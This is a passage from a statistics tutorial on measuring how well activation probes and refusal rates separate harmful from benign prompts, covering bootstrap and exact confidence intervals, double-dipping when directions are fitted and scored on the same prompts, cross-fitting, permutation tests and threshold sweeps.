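$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of prompt $i$ in cluster $c$. To calculate it, we add up the distances from the overall mean within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares, take the root and divide by the number of prompts. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the totals are large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, the distances partly cancel.

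Copying each invented harmful score ten times, as in the earlier example, reduced the ordinary standard error from 0.29 to 0.09. The clustered formula, with each set of copies as one cluster, gives 0.28. In real evaluations, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test.

### Why the percentile interval is too narrow

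The interval described above is called the percentile interval. We can see its main fault using the raw gap of 1.00, because we can calculate the result of unlimited resampling directly for a difference between means.

The bootstrap treats the ten observed harmful scores as the whole population. A population's variance is the average squared distance from its mean, which here is 7.62/10 = 0.762. The usual estimate divides by 9 instead, because scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, and gives 0.847. Resampling therefore starts from a variance that is 10 percent too small.

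$$SE_{\text{boot}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.762}{10} + \frac{0.620}{10}} = 0.372, \qquad SE_{\text{usual}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.847}{10} + \frac{0.689}{10}} = 0.392$$

The multiplier makes the percentile interval narrower still. Resampled gaps are roughly normal, so their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie about 1.96 standard errors from the centre, whereas the t interval uses 2.10 for two categories of ten. The percentile interval is 1.00 ± 0.73 (about 0.27 to 1.73), and the t interval is 1.00 ± 0.82 (0.18 to 1.82).

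If the scores are normally distributed, a nominal 95 percent interval built like this covers the true gap about 92 percent of the time. Coverage is about 88 percent with five prompts per category and 94.7 percent with a hundred. Drawing nine prompts instead of ten from each category would restore the standard error of the gap to exactly 0.392, but the multiplier would still be too small.

The same shrinkage tends to inflate d. The variances within the two resampled categories average 0.762 and 0.620 instead of 0.847 and 0.689, so the denominator of d tends to be too small. That alone raises a typical resampled d from 1.14 to about 1.20. The upward bias that Hedges described also affects every resample and raises the average to about 1.24.

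So the observed d is probably a little too large, and resampling inflates it further. The percentile interval for d is wide, running from roughly 0.3 to 2.4, and both ends are too high. Using Hedges' g in each resample removes most of the bias from dividing by an estimated standard deviation, but it doesn't correct for the reduced spread of the resampled scores.

### Other intervals from the same resamples

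The basic interval corrects for the shift by reflecting the resampled d values around the observed one. If resampled values tend to exceed 1.14, the observed d probably exceeds the true one by a similar amount, so the interval should move down instead of up. Its lower end is twice the observed d minus the upper percentile, and its upper end is twice the observed d minus the lower percentile. For the invented data, the interval is roughly −0.1 to 2.0.

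Reflection works well when the error has the same distribution whatever the true effect. The error in d doesn't meet this condition because it is larger for larger effects. Here, reflecting the long upper tail makes the interval extend below zero. The basic interval can also contain impossible values, such as an AUC above 1 or a refusal rate below 0.

The BCa interval (for "bias-corrected and accelerated") stays with the resampled values but chooses different percentiles. Its lower one is

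$$\alpha_{\text{low}} = \Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

and the upper one has +1.96 in place of −1.96. The bias correction $z_0$ comes from the share of resampled values below the observed one, and is zero when that share is half. The acceleration $a$ measures how fast the standard error changes with the true effect. Analysts usually estimate it by leaving out one prompt at a time and recalculating the statistic.

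Roughly 45 percent of resampled d values fall below 1.14 in the invented data. With $a$ set to zero, BCa would then use the 1.4th and 95.6th percentiles, which moves both ends of the interval down. But both ends still come from the resampled values, whose distribution is built from too small a variance. With ten prompts, the estimates of $z_0$ and $a$ are also rough.

The bootstrap-t interval estimates the multiplier from the data instead of using 1.96 or 2.10. In each resample, the analyst subtracts the observed statistic from the resampled one and divides by a standard error calculated from that resample. The percentiles of these ratios become the multipliers, which can differ between the two sides of the interval. This is often the most accurate option for means of skewed scores. However, it needs a standard error for every resample, and it becomes erratic when some resamples have almost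 no spread, which can happen with refusals coded 0 and 1 or judge scores that take only a few values.

### Intervals for d from a formula

The simplest alternative to resampling is the large-sample standard error of d:

$$SE(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_H + n_B}{n_H n_B} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_H + n_B)}}$$

The first term reflects uncertainty in the gap and the second reflects uncertainty in the standard deviation. For the invented data, the terms are 0.200 and 0.033, so most of the uncertainty comes from the gap. The standard error is 0.48, and 1.14 ± 1.96 × 0.48 gives an interval from 0.20 to 2.09.

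The noncentral t interval is exact when both categories are normal with equal spread. It starts from the ordinary t statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error, or 1.00/0.392 = 2.55 here. This statistic follows Student's t distribution if the true effect is zero, and a shifted, skewed version called the noncentral t if the true effect is δ. The shift is $\delta\sqrt{n_H n_B/(n_H+n_B)}$, or 2.24δ here.

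The lower end of the interval is the δ for which a t statistic of 2.55 or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the δ for which 2.55 or less would be equally rare. A computer finds these values, 0.18 and 2.08, by trial and error. The interval is for the true effect, so multiplying its ends by the small-sample correction factor that turns d into g would be a mistake.

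| Quantity | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap, 1.00 | Student's t | 0.18 to 1.82 |
| Raw gap, 1.00 | Percentile bootstrap | 0.27 to 1.73 |
| Cohen's d, 1.14 | Large-sample formula | 0.20 to 2.09 |
| Cohen's d, 1.14 | Noncentral t | 0.18 to 2.08 |
| Cohen's d, 1.14 | Percentile bootstrap | roughly 0.3 to 2.4 |
| Cohen's d, 1.14 | Basic bootstrap | roughly −0.1 to 2.0 |

The two formulas give nearly the same interval here. Both intervals include an effect that Cohen would call small and one almost twice the observed size, so the choice of formula matters far less than having only twenty prompts.

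With matched pairs, the same method gives an exact interval for $d_z$, using the number of pairs minus one as the degrees of freedom. It does not give an exact interval for the ordinary d, because the sampling error of d depends on the true correlation within pairs, which the analyst also has to estimate. Resampling whole pairs accounts for that correlation automatically, which is a good reason to use the bootstrap if there are enough pairs.

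The AUC can have an interval too. Its standard error comes from two sets of shares: the share of benign prompts that each harmful prompt scores above, and the share of harmful prompts that score above each benign prompt. Dividing the variance of each set by ten, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.10 for the AUC of 0.80. The plain interval is 0.60 to 1.00, which reaches the maximum. Doing the calculation on the log odds of the AUC and converting back gives 0.53 to 0.93, which is more believable for two categories that overlap this much.

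### What simulations show about coverage

Researchers can measure coverage directly in a simulation because they choose the true effect. They generate thousands of artificial studies and count how many of the intervals contain that effect. Most of these simulation studies come from psychology and general statistics.

For ordinary means, Hesterberg (2015), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, found the percentile interval less accurate than the t interval in small samples and more accurate in larger ones. A longer version from 2014 states that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples". According to Diez, of the free-textbook project OpenIntro, the t interval did better in Hesterberg's simulations until the sample size reached 35 or more. Diez adds that the percentile interval does especially badly when the population is skewed and the sample is very small.

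That last result is a problem because researchers often choose the bootstrap when scores are skewed. Kirby and Gerlanc (2013) recommend it over the noncentral t interval whenever the scores are not normal or their distribution is unknown, which they consider the usual situation in research. The noncentral t interval does lose its coverage guarantee without normality. But ten scores represent a long tail poorly, and resampling them cannot add extreme values that the batch missed.

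In 2005 the methodologist Ken Kelley used simulations with non-normal scores to compare the noncentral t interval for d with two bootstrap intervals, percentile and BCa. He recommended the BCa interval, calculated around Hedges' corrected estimate instead of the raw d. This interval removes much of the upward bias described above, which the percentile interval leaves in.

Unequal spreads, like those of the jailbreak and safe prompts in *RAS*, also make it harder to construct an accurate interval. In *Confidence Intervals For An Effect Size When Variances Are Not Equal*, Algina, Keselman and Penfield (2006) tested the classic standardized difference and a robust version, each with theoretical and bootstrap critical values. The robust version uses trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest scores, and a Winsorized variance, which replaces those scores with the nearest remaining ones.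 Only the robust version with bootstrap critical values had generally accurate coverage. In earlier simulations, this kind of interval covered the true value between 94.0 and 97.1 percent of the time.

The robust interval does not make the bootstrap reliable for ordinary d, because it is for a different quantity. That quantity measures the gap between typical prompts and gives less weight to extreme ones. For a detector, the extreme benign prompts may be the ones that cause the false alarms.

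The wider literature is more favourable to the bootstrap. *Quantifying Uncertainty*, a 2024 review of earlier comparisons of bootstrap methods, found very few cases in which a traditional interval beat the best-performing bootstrap interval, and one of those cases used samples of only 13 and 15. However, an analyst with one data set has to choose a bootstrap method without knowing which will perform best.

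The noncentral t interval seems the best choice for the invented data. The scores are roughly symmetrical, the two spreads are similar, and ten prompts per category is far too few for percentile intervals to perform comparably. With fifty skewed scores in each category, a BCa interval around g would be more attractive, and disagreement between it and the noncentral t interval would suggest that the shape of the scores matters.

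### Intervals for refusal rates

A more obvious failure occurs with refusal rates. If a model refuses all 20 harmful prompts in a batch, every resample consists of 20 refusals, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. The usual standard error is also zero. Both methods would therefore show no uncertainty about the refusal rate, although 20 prompts are too few to establish that it is perfect.

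This happens in published evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, plotted intervals for several language models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. Some of the ordinary intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range from 0 to 1. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages of many independent scores are close to normally distributed.)

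Wilson's interval avoids both faults by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. It contains every true rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate. For 20 refusals in 20, the lower end is 0.84. At a true rate of 0.84 the standard error is 0.082, and 1.96 times that is 0.16, just enough to reach the observed 1.00. The interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00. For 90 refusals in 100, Wilson's interval is 0.83 to 0.94 and the ordinary one is 0.84 to 0.96, so the correction is smaller but still visible.

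The Clopper-Pearson interval is a stricter alternative. It guarantees at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true rate, but is usually wider than necessary. For 20 out of 20, its lower bound is 0.83.

To compute a Bayesian interval, the analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each refusal rate is before seeing any data, and updates it with the results. If all rates from 0 to 1 start out equally plausible, the updated distribution after $k$ refusals in $n$ prompts is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. For 20 refusals in 20 prompts, the middle 95 percent of this distribution runs from 0.84 to 0.999. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying in this interval, a claim that 95 percent coverage alone would not justify.

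The comparison between categories needs an interval for the difference between two rates. In the earlier example the model refused 18 of 20 harmful prompts and 4 of 20 benign ones, a difference of 0.70. The ordinary formula gives 0.48 to 0.92. Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates, which are 0.70 to 0.97 for the harmful prompts and 0.08 to 0.42 for the benign ones:

$$\text{lower} = 0.70 - \sqrt{(0.90-0.70)^2 + (0.42-0.20)^2} \approx 0.40$$

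$$\text{upper} = 0.70 + \sqrt{(0.97-0.90)^2 + (0.20-0.08)^2} \approx 0.84$$

The lower end uses the distances from the harmful rate down to its lower limit and from the benign rate up to its upper limit, because the true difference would be smaller if the harmful rate were overestimated or the benign rate underestimated. The interval extends further below the observed difference than above it because the true refusal rate could plausibly be further below an observed 0.90 than above it.

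Bowyer and colleagues agree that Newcombe's method is better than the ordinary formula, but object that it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. They prefer to draw a few thousand pairs of rates from the two beta distributions, subtract one rate from the other in each pair, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences. For these refusals, that gives a similar interval, about 0.4 to 0.8. The same draws also give an interval for the odds ratio, which the ordinary formula can't provide.

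### The argument over the central limit theorem

Miller's advice to evaluators conflicts with that of Bowyer and colleagues. Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem, clustered when questions come in groups, and reports 95 percent intervals of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. He regards bootstrapping as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. He points out that the theorem applies to any score with finite variance, provided there are many questions.

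Bowyer and colleagues tested how many questions are enough. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial data sets of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all, and they repeated the experiment five times. They calculated normal-theory, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for every data set, using 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap. For single rates, they also calculated Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

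The normal-theory and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent normal-theory intervals covered it only 92.5 percent of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson and Bayesian intervals, which came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size. Replacing 1.96 with the larger t multiplier did not fix the coverage for rates. It improved coverage of the difference between two models, but in the smallest samples the intervals were more than 1 wide, which made them practically useless.

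The shortfall in coverage averages 2.5 points but can be much larger near 0 and 1, where safety scores often lie. If a model's true refusal rate is 0.99, it will refuse all of 100 harmful prompts about 37 percent of the time. The ordinary interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. Its coverage at that rate is about 63 percent, compared with 92 percent for Wilson's interval.

The simulation's design favours the Bayesian method. The true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals used as their prior, so their average coverage is correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch by generating data from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior, including cases where the model was expected to do very well or very badly. Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal-theory intervals. Wilson's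 interval uses no prior, so this objection does not apply to its good results.

Much of the disagreement is about sample size. Miller's examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works with thousands. They don't name a cut-off because the number needed depends on the case. They also argue that the better methods are about as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Their advice is safer for refusal rates measured on ten to a few hundred prompts.

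Their results do not extend to Cohen's d, because every simulated outcome was either a success or a failure. With projections, the standard error does not shrink towards zero as the mean approaches a limit, and the t interval has exact coverage for normally distributed scores even with ten prompts. Miller's approach, with the t multiplier in place of 1.96, is therefore still reasonable for the raw gap between two categories of continuous scores. His exception for complicated estimators applies to d itself.

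Clustered refusals are the hardest case. In the simulations with clustered questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave too little coverage when samples were small, as did Wilson's interval, which treats every question as independent. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes. It gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate, and estimates from the data how much those rates differ. An analyst with forty prompts from five templates can fit such a model with Bowyer and colleagues' short program, but the interval will probably be wide because there are only five independent templates.

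## When the metric was fitted to the same prompts

The intervals so far assume that each score does not depend on the other prompts in the batch. This is true of refusals, and of projections onto a direction fitted to prompts outside the batch. But an analyst with only one batch may fit a direction to its prompts and then score the same prompts on it. The analyst may also repeat this at every layer and keep the layer with the largest d. Both steps inflate d, and in a small batch they can produce a large d even when the categories do not differ.

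### Separation from pure noise

In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) drew two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. When they projected these points onto the classifier's direction, the samples were very well separated.

The size of this effect is easiest to derive for a difference between means. Suppose each activation has $p$ entries of independent normal noise with variance 1, and both categories have the same true mean. With $n$ prompts per category, each entry of a category's average has variance $1/n$, so each entry of the difference between the averages has variance $2/n$. The squared length of that difference is the sum of $p$ squared entries, so it averages $2p/n$. The two averages are therefore about $\sqrt{2p/n}$ apart, although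 the true distance is zero.

As Wei and colleagues show, the gap between the mean projected scores is exactly this length:

$$\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_B = (\bar{a}_H - \bar{a}_B)\cdot\frac{\bar{a}_H - \bar{a}_B}{\lVert \bar{a}_H - \bar{a}_B\rVert} = \lVert \bar{a}_H - \bar{a}_B\rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}$$

The standard deviation within each category stays close to 1, because in normal data the averages are independent of the scatter around them. So d is also about $\sqrt{2p/n}$. With p = 50 dimensions and n = 16 prompts per category, d is about √(100/16) = 2.5. About 95 percent of such batches would give a d between 1.8 and 3.5.

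The inflation arises because each prompt helps determine the direction that scores it. Each harmful prompt contributes one sixteenth of the harmful average. The dot product of its activation with itself averages 50, so this contribution adds 50/16 = 3.1 to its dot product with the difference vector. Dividing by the vector's length of 2.5 gives an increase of 1.25 in its score. The benign average is subtracted, so each benign prompt's contribution lowers its score by 1.25. These shifts account for the whole gap of 2.5. New prompts did not help determine the direction, so the expected d on them is zero.

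Adding prompts reduces the noise value slowly. With 50 dimensions, reducing it to 0.2 would take 2,500 prompts per category. If the direction for the invented data had come from the same twenty prompts, pure noise in only six or seven dimensions would have been enough to produce the observed d of 1.14.

If the categories do differ, and their true averages are Δ standard deviations apart, the signal and the noise combine:

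$$d_{\text{same prompts}} \approx \sqrt{\Delta^2 + \frac{2p}{n}}, \qquad d_{\text{new prompts}} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2p/n}}$$

If the true separation is 1.5, with the same 50 dimensions and 16 prompts, d is about 2.9 on the fitting prompts and 0.77 on new ones. The value on new prompts is below 1.5 because noise has also tilted the fitted direction away from the best one.

### Correlated activations

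Real activations have thousands of entries, but the entries are correlated and some vary far more than others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each category, and let tr be the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared gap then averages 2 tr(Σ)/n. The fitted direction leans towards directions with high variance, so the variance of the scores along it is about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ) instead of 1. Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives

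$$d^2 \approx \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

The second fraction, called the participation ratio or effective dimension, replaces $p$. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum of variances. It equals the full width if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance.

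Suppose a layer is 5,120 entries wide, with a variance of 10 in each of ten uncorrelated directions and 0.01 in each of the rest. The effective dimension is about 23, and with 16 prompts per category, noise alone gives a d of 1.7. If all 5,120 directions had equal variance, d would be 25. Noise does not necessarily produce a larger d in wider models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the participation ratios of the prompt-related subspaces it measures did not rise with model width.

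Estimating the effective dimension from the same small batch gives too low a number. With 50 equal dimensions and 32 prompts, the estimate would be about 19, which predicts a noise d of 1.5 instead of 2.5. *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes that the ratio can mislead when dimensions far outnumber examples, and compares its trends with those from other estimators. A few hundred extra prompts, with each category's mean subtracted, would give a better estimate.

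Matched pairs reduce the inflation of the ordinary d, because subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes the noise they share. If paired activations have a correlation of 0.8 in every entry, the d produced by noise alone in the 50-dimensional example falls from 2.5 to 1.1. But the same noise gives a $d_z$, which divides by the spread of the differences, of about $\sqrt{p/n}$, or 1.8 in this example, whatever the correlation.

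Low effective dimension gives less protection when the analyst uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix and so gives more weight to directions with little variance. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which the number of dimensions is at least the number of examples minus one. Some directions then project all examples of one class to a single value and all examples of the other class to another. With 32 prompts, 31 dimensions are enough for this to happen, and d is then undefined because the spread within categories is zero. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses LDA directions but blends the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. Without this step, F1 on its test data fell by up to 27 points when training data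 were scarce.

### Keeping the best layer

Choosing the layer with the largest d inflates d even if every direction was fitted to other prompts. With 16 prompts per category and no true difference, d varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The largest of 48 independent values averages 2.2 standard deviations above zero, so the best of 48 layers would have a d of about 0.8, which is large by Cohen's labels. Trying two token positions and three metrics at each layer gives 288 candidates and raises the expected maximum to about 1.0.

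These figures are upper estimates because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores rise and fall together. If 48 layers behaved like five independent ones, the expected maximum would be 0.4. But when the analyst also fits a direction at each layer to the same prompts, the scores are already inflated before the best layer is selected. In the 50-dimensional example, keeping the best of five independent layers raises the typical d from 2.5 to about 3.0.

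Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, use a weather station in Alaska to illustrate how selection can inflate correlations. They correlated its temperature readings with 3,315 New York stocks and other securities over ten trading days and kept only those whose correlations passed a high threshold. The average correlation among those they kept was −0.87.

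### The precedent in neuroscience

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, often from only a dozen or so people. Researchers usually pick some voxels for closer analysis, and in 2009 they argued publicly about how they picked them.

Vul and colleagues wanted to know why so many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality, when neither measurement seemed reliable enough to allow correlations that high. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated the correlations. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had selected voxels that correlated highly with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues repeated the procedure on pure noise, with 10 simulated subjects and 10,000 voxels, and again found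 very high correlations.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers they checked, which were published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of those 57 papers were wrong, because the distortion may be small and a claim may not depend on the distorted result.

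In one of their experiments, they tried to tell from brain activity which of two judgments people were making and what kind of object people were viewing. They selected voxels using all the data before dividing it into training and test halves. Accuracy was above 90 percent for both questions, but random numbers gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels independently of the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the judgment in the real data. Accuracy for the object fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. An analyst who picks a layer using all the prompts and then splits them for fitting and scoring makes the same mistake.

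Several researchers thought Vul and colleagues had gone too far. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defends searching the whole brain for correlations as a valid, single-step way to find regions with a reliable relationship. Nichols and Poline (2009) objected that Vul and colleagues' call to retract or restate results cast suspicion on sound methods. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds.

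The defence of whole-brain searches justifies using them to detect an effect, but it does not make the reported effect size accurate. A test that corrects for searching 48 layers can show that at least one of them separates harmful from benign prompts, but the d reported for the layer with the largest effect is still too large.

### Why the bootstrap does not remove the bias

Resampling the 32 scores while keeping the fitted direction fixed does not remove the bias. Each score already includes the shift of 1.25 up or down, so every resample includes it too. For a d of 2.5, the large-sample formula gives an interval of 1.6 to 3.4, and a bootstrap interval would also lie far from zero. Resampling measures only how much d varies for this one direction, and the bias arose earlier, when the direction was fitted to the prompts.

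Refitting the direction in every resample makes the gap larger. The two averages are 2.5 apart in the observed batch. Resampling adds new noise to both averages, and the refitted direction includes that noise too. The squared lengths of the observed gap and the new noise add up to roughly 6.25 + 5.86 = 12.1, so the typical resampled gap is about 3.5. The second term is slightly smaller because the bootstrap underestimates the variance in small samples. The data also spread out more along the refitted direction, so d rises less than the gap, but its resampled values are still far from zero.

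The basic interval, which mirrors resampled values around the observed one, would move the centre for the gap only to 2 × 2.5 − 3.5 = 1.5. Subtraction works much better on the squared scale, where it gives 6.25 − 5.86 = 0.39. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) describes a 1996 test by Bai and Saranadasa that uses this idea. Their statistic is the squared distance between two sample means minus an estimate of its noise. It corrects the distance between the categories, but not the d that a fitted direction will achieve on new prompts.

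### Fitting on some prompts and scoring others

The simplest remedy is to make every choice about the metric, including direction, layer, token position and scaling, on one set of prompts and then calculate d once on another. Because the metric was not fitted to the second set, the scores there are ordinary measurements and the earlier intervals apply. Each matched pair or cluster must stay within one set, because a paraphrase of a prompt used for fitting is not really a new prompt.

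With only 16 pairs, holding out half for testing makes d both smaller and less certain. If the noise example has a true separation of 1.5 and, for simplicity, no correlation within pairs, the expected d on the eight held-out pairs is only 0.59, because fitting on the other eight gives a noisier direction. The interval around a d of 0.59 would run from about −0.4 to 1.6.

Fitting on outside prompts avoids most of this problem. A direction fitted on 200 public prompts per category would give an expected d of 1.36 and leave all 16 pairs for scoring. That calculation assumes the categories differ in the same way in the public prompts as in the 16 pairs. If they don't, a low d may only mean the direction transfers badly.

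Recent studies of activations often use separate prompts for fitting and evaluation, at least for the direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computes mean differences from training prompts and evaluates them on a held-out test set. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, divided about 100,000 prompts 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. Choices such as the layer should be made on the validation set, although they used only the final layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* fits its directions on the training split of one dataset and, for most of its benchmarks, scores prompts from other datasets. It also uses the projections from all layers, so it doesn't need to select the best one.

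Prompts from a different source are a harder test than a random split. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* evaluates deception probes on three held-out datasets. When activations were restricted to a few principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the training data, the probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test distribution. This fits the noise formula, in which using fewer dimensions reduces overfitting, although removing features that don't transfer may matter just as much. Choosing the components is difficult, however. Those chosen by a language model closed 78 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best case on one dataset but only 25 percent on another.

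Using separate prompts is easier than making every analysis choice on separate data. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which system prompts bring back harmful behaviour that an earlier training method had suppressed. They measured activations on one set of questions and behaviour on another, so shared question content could not create the correlation between them. But they kept the layer with the highest observed correlation, which can inflate the result. According to a figure caption, the layer sweep used held-out system prompts. That would solve the problem if the final correlations came from different prompts, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.89 for activations and 0.67 for text similarity, which has no layer to choose.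 Choosing the best layer could account for some of that difference.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every prompt for both fitting and scoring, but never in the same round. With 16 pairs, the analyst leaves out one pair, fits the direction on the other 15, and scores the pair left out. After 16 rounds, every prompt has a score from a direction fitted without it. An analyst who also chooses a layer must choose it again in each round, using only the 15 fitting pairs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues make the same point about selecting voxels in brain imaging.

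The directions differ slightly between rounds, so the scores can have different zero points. Subtracting the midpoint of the two fitting averages before projecting puts them on a more comparable footing. The expected values of d in the noise example are:

| Analysis of 16 pairs | No true difference | True separation of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and score on the same 16 pairs | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Fit on 8 pairs, score the other 8 | 0 | 0.59 |
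| Cross-fit, leaving out one pair at a time | 0 | 0.75 |

Cross-fitting recovers most of what the split loses, but the 16 differences between paired scores are no longer independent. Pair A helps fit the direction used to score pair B, and vice versa, so a chance similarity between them counts twice. If the categories do not differ, the true standard error of the mean gap is about 1.4 times what the usual formula gives, so a nominal 95 percent interval covers zero only about 83 percent of the time. Cross-fitting corrects the estimate of d, but testing whether d differs from zero requires another method.

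### Shuffling the labels and repeating everything

A permutation test compares the real result with results from meaningless labels. It allows for overfitting only if every shuffle goes through the whole analysis:

1. Run the full analysis on the real labels, including fitting a direction at every layer and keeping the best layer, and record the final statistic.
2. Toss a coin for each matched pair and swap its two labels on heads. For independent prompts, shuffle all the labels and keep the category sizes the same.
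3. Go back to the activations, refit every direction, choose the best layer again, and record the new statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 9,999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled statistics at least as large as the real one, divided by 10,000.

In the noise example, shuffled labels also give a d of about 2.5, so the 2.5 from the real labels is not unusual. Wei and colleagues got the same kind of result with their two identical samples, where the separation under the real labels was typical of the separation under shuffled ones. If the analyst kept the direction fitted to the real labels and shuffled only the labels of the finished scores, pure noise would look highly significant.

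The choice of statistic affects what a small p-value means. Wei and colleagues compared two samples with equal means but different distributions. When they shuffled the labels, the raw gap between the means was not significant, but the t statistic was. Both results were correct, because the t statistic also responds to differences in spread, as does Cohen's d. The raw gap is therefore safer for a claim about means, and with equal numbers of prompts and normal data, its test is exact even if the spreads differ. Raw gaps can be compared between layers with different scales if each layer's activations are first divided by their overall spread, calculated without labels.

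Sixteen pairs allow 65,536 patterns of swaps. Swapping every pair reverses the direction and leaves the gap unchanged, so there are 32,768 distinct results, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00003. The test takes little compute because the analyst can store the activations and never has to run the model again. Its main limitation is low power. With 50 noise dimensions, one layer and a true separation of 1.5, it would reach the 5 percent level only about half the time, compared with about 30 percent for a one-sided test after an eight-eight split.

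The permutation test doesn't estimate d for new prompts, so it works best together with cross-fitting. The analyst can report the cross-fitted d and also use it as the test statistic, repeating all 16 rounds for each shuffle. With 48 layers and 1,000 shuffles, this means computing 768,000 directions. An ordinary computer can handle this because each direction is the difference between two averages.

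## Choosing a threshold by trying them all

Since the harmful and benign scores in the invented data overlap, every threshold misses some harmful prompts, flags some benign ones, or both. The usual way to choose one is a threshold sweep, which tries every candidate and keeps the one that does best on a chosen criterion. The hard part is choosing the criterion, because different criteria give very different thresholds for the same twenty scores.

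### The sweep

The analyst puts all twenty scores in one ascending list, keeps each score's category label, and then works upwards:

1. Start with a threshold below the lowest score. It flags all ten harmful and all ten benign prompts. Calculate the criterion from these two counts.
2. Raise the threshold to the midpoint between the next two scores. It has now passed one more prompt, so subtract one from the harmful or the benign count, and recalculate the criterion.
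3. Repeat until the threshold is above the highest score and flags nothing.
4. Keep the threshold with the best value.

Twenty distinct scores require only 21 candidate thresholds, one in each of the 19 gaps between scores and one at each end. Any threshold above 1.7 and up to 1.8 flags the same eleven prompts, so one candidate in that gap is enough. Ties reduce the number further. Nadaf's judge used about ten distinct values, which would leave about eleven candidates.

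Most of the 21 can't win either. If the score just below a threshold is harmful, lowering the threshold catches one more harmful prompt and adds no false alarm. If the score just above it is benign, raising the threshold removes a false alarm and misses nothing new. In the invented data, that leaves six thresholds with a benign score just below and a harmful one just above:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 10) | Benign flagged (of 10) | Youden's J | F1 | F0.2 |
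|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.741 | 0.598 |
| 1.35 | 9 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| 1.75 | 8 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| 1.95 | 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
| 2.25 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| 3.00 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.462 | 0.918 |

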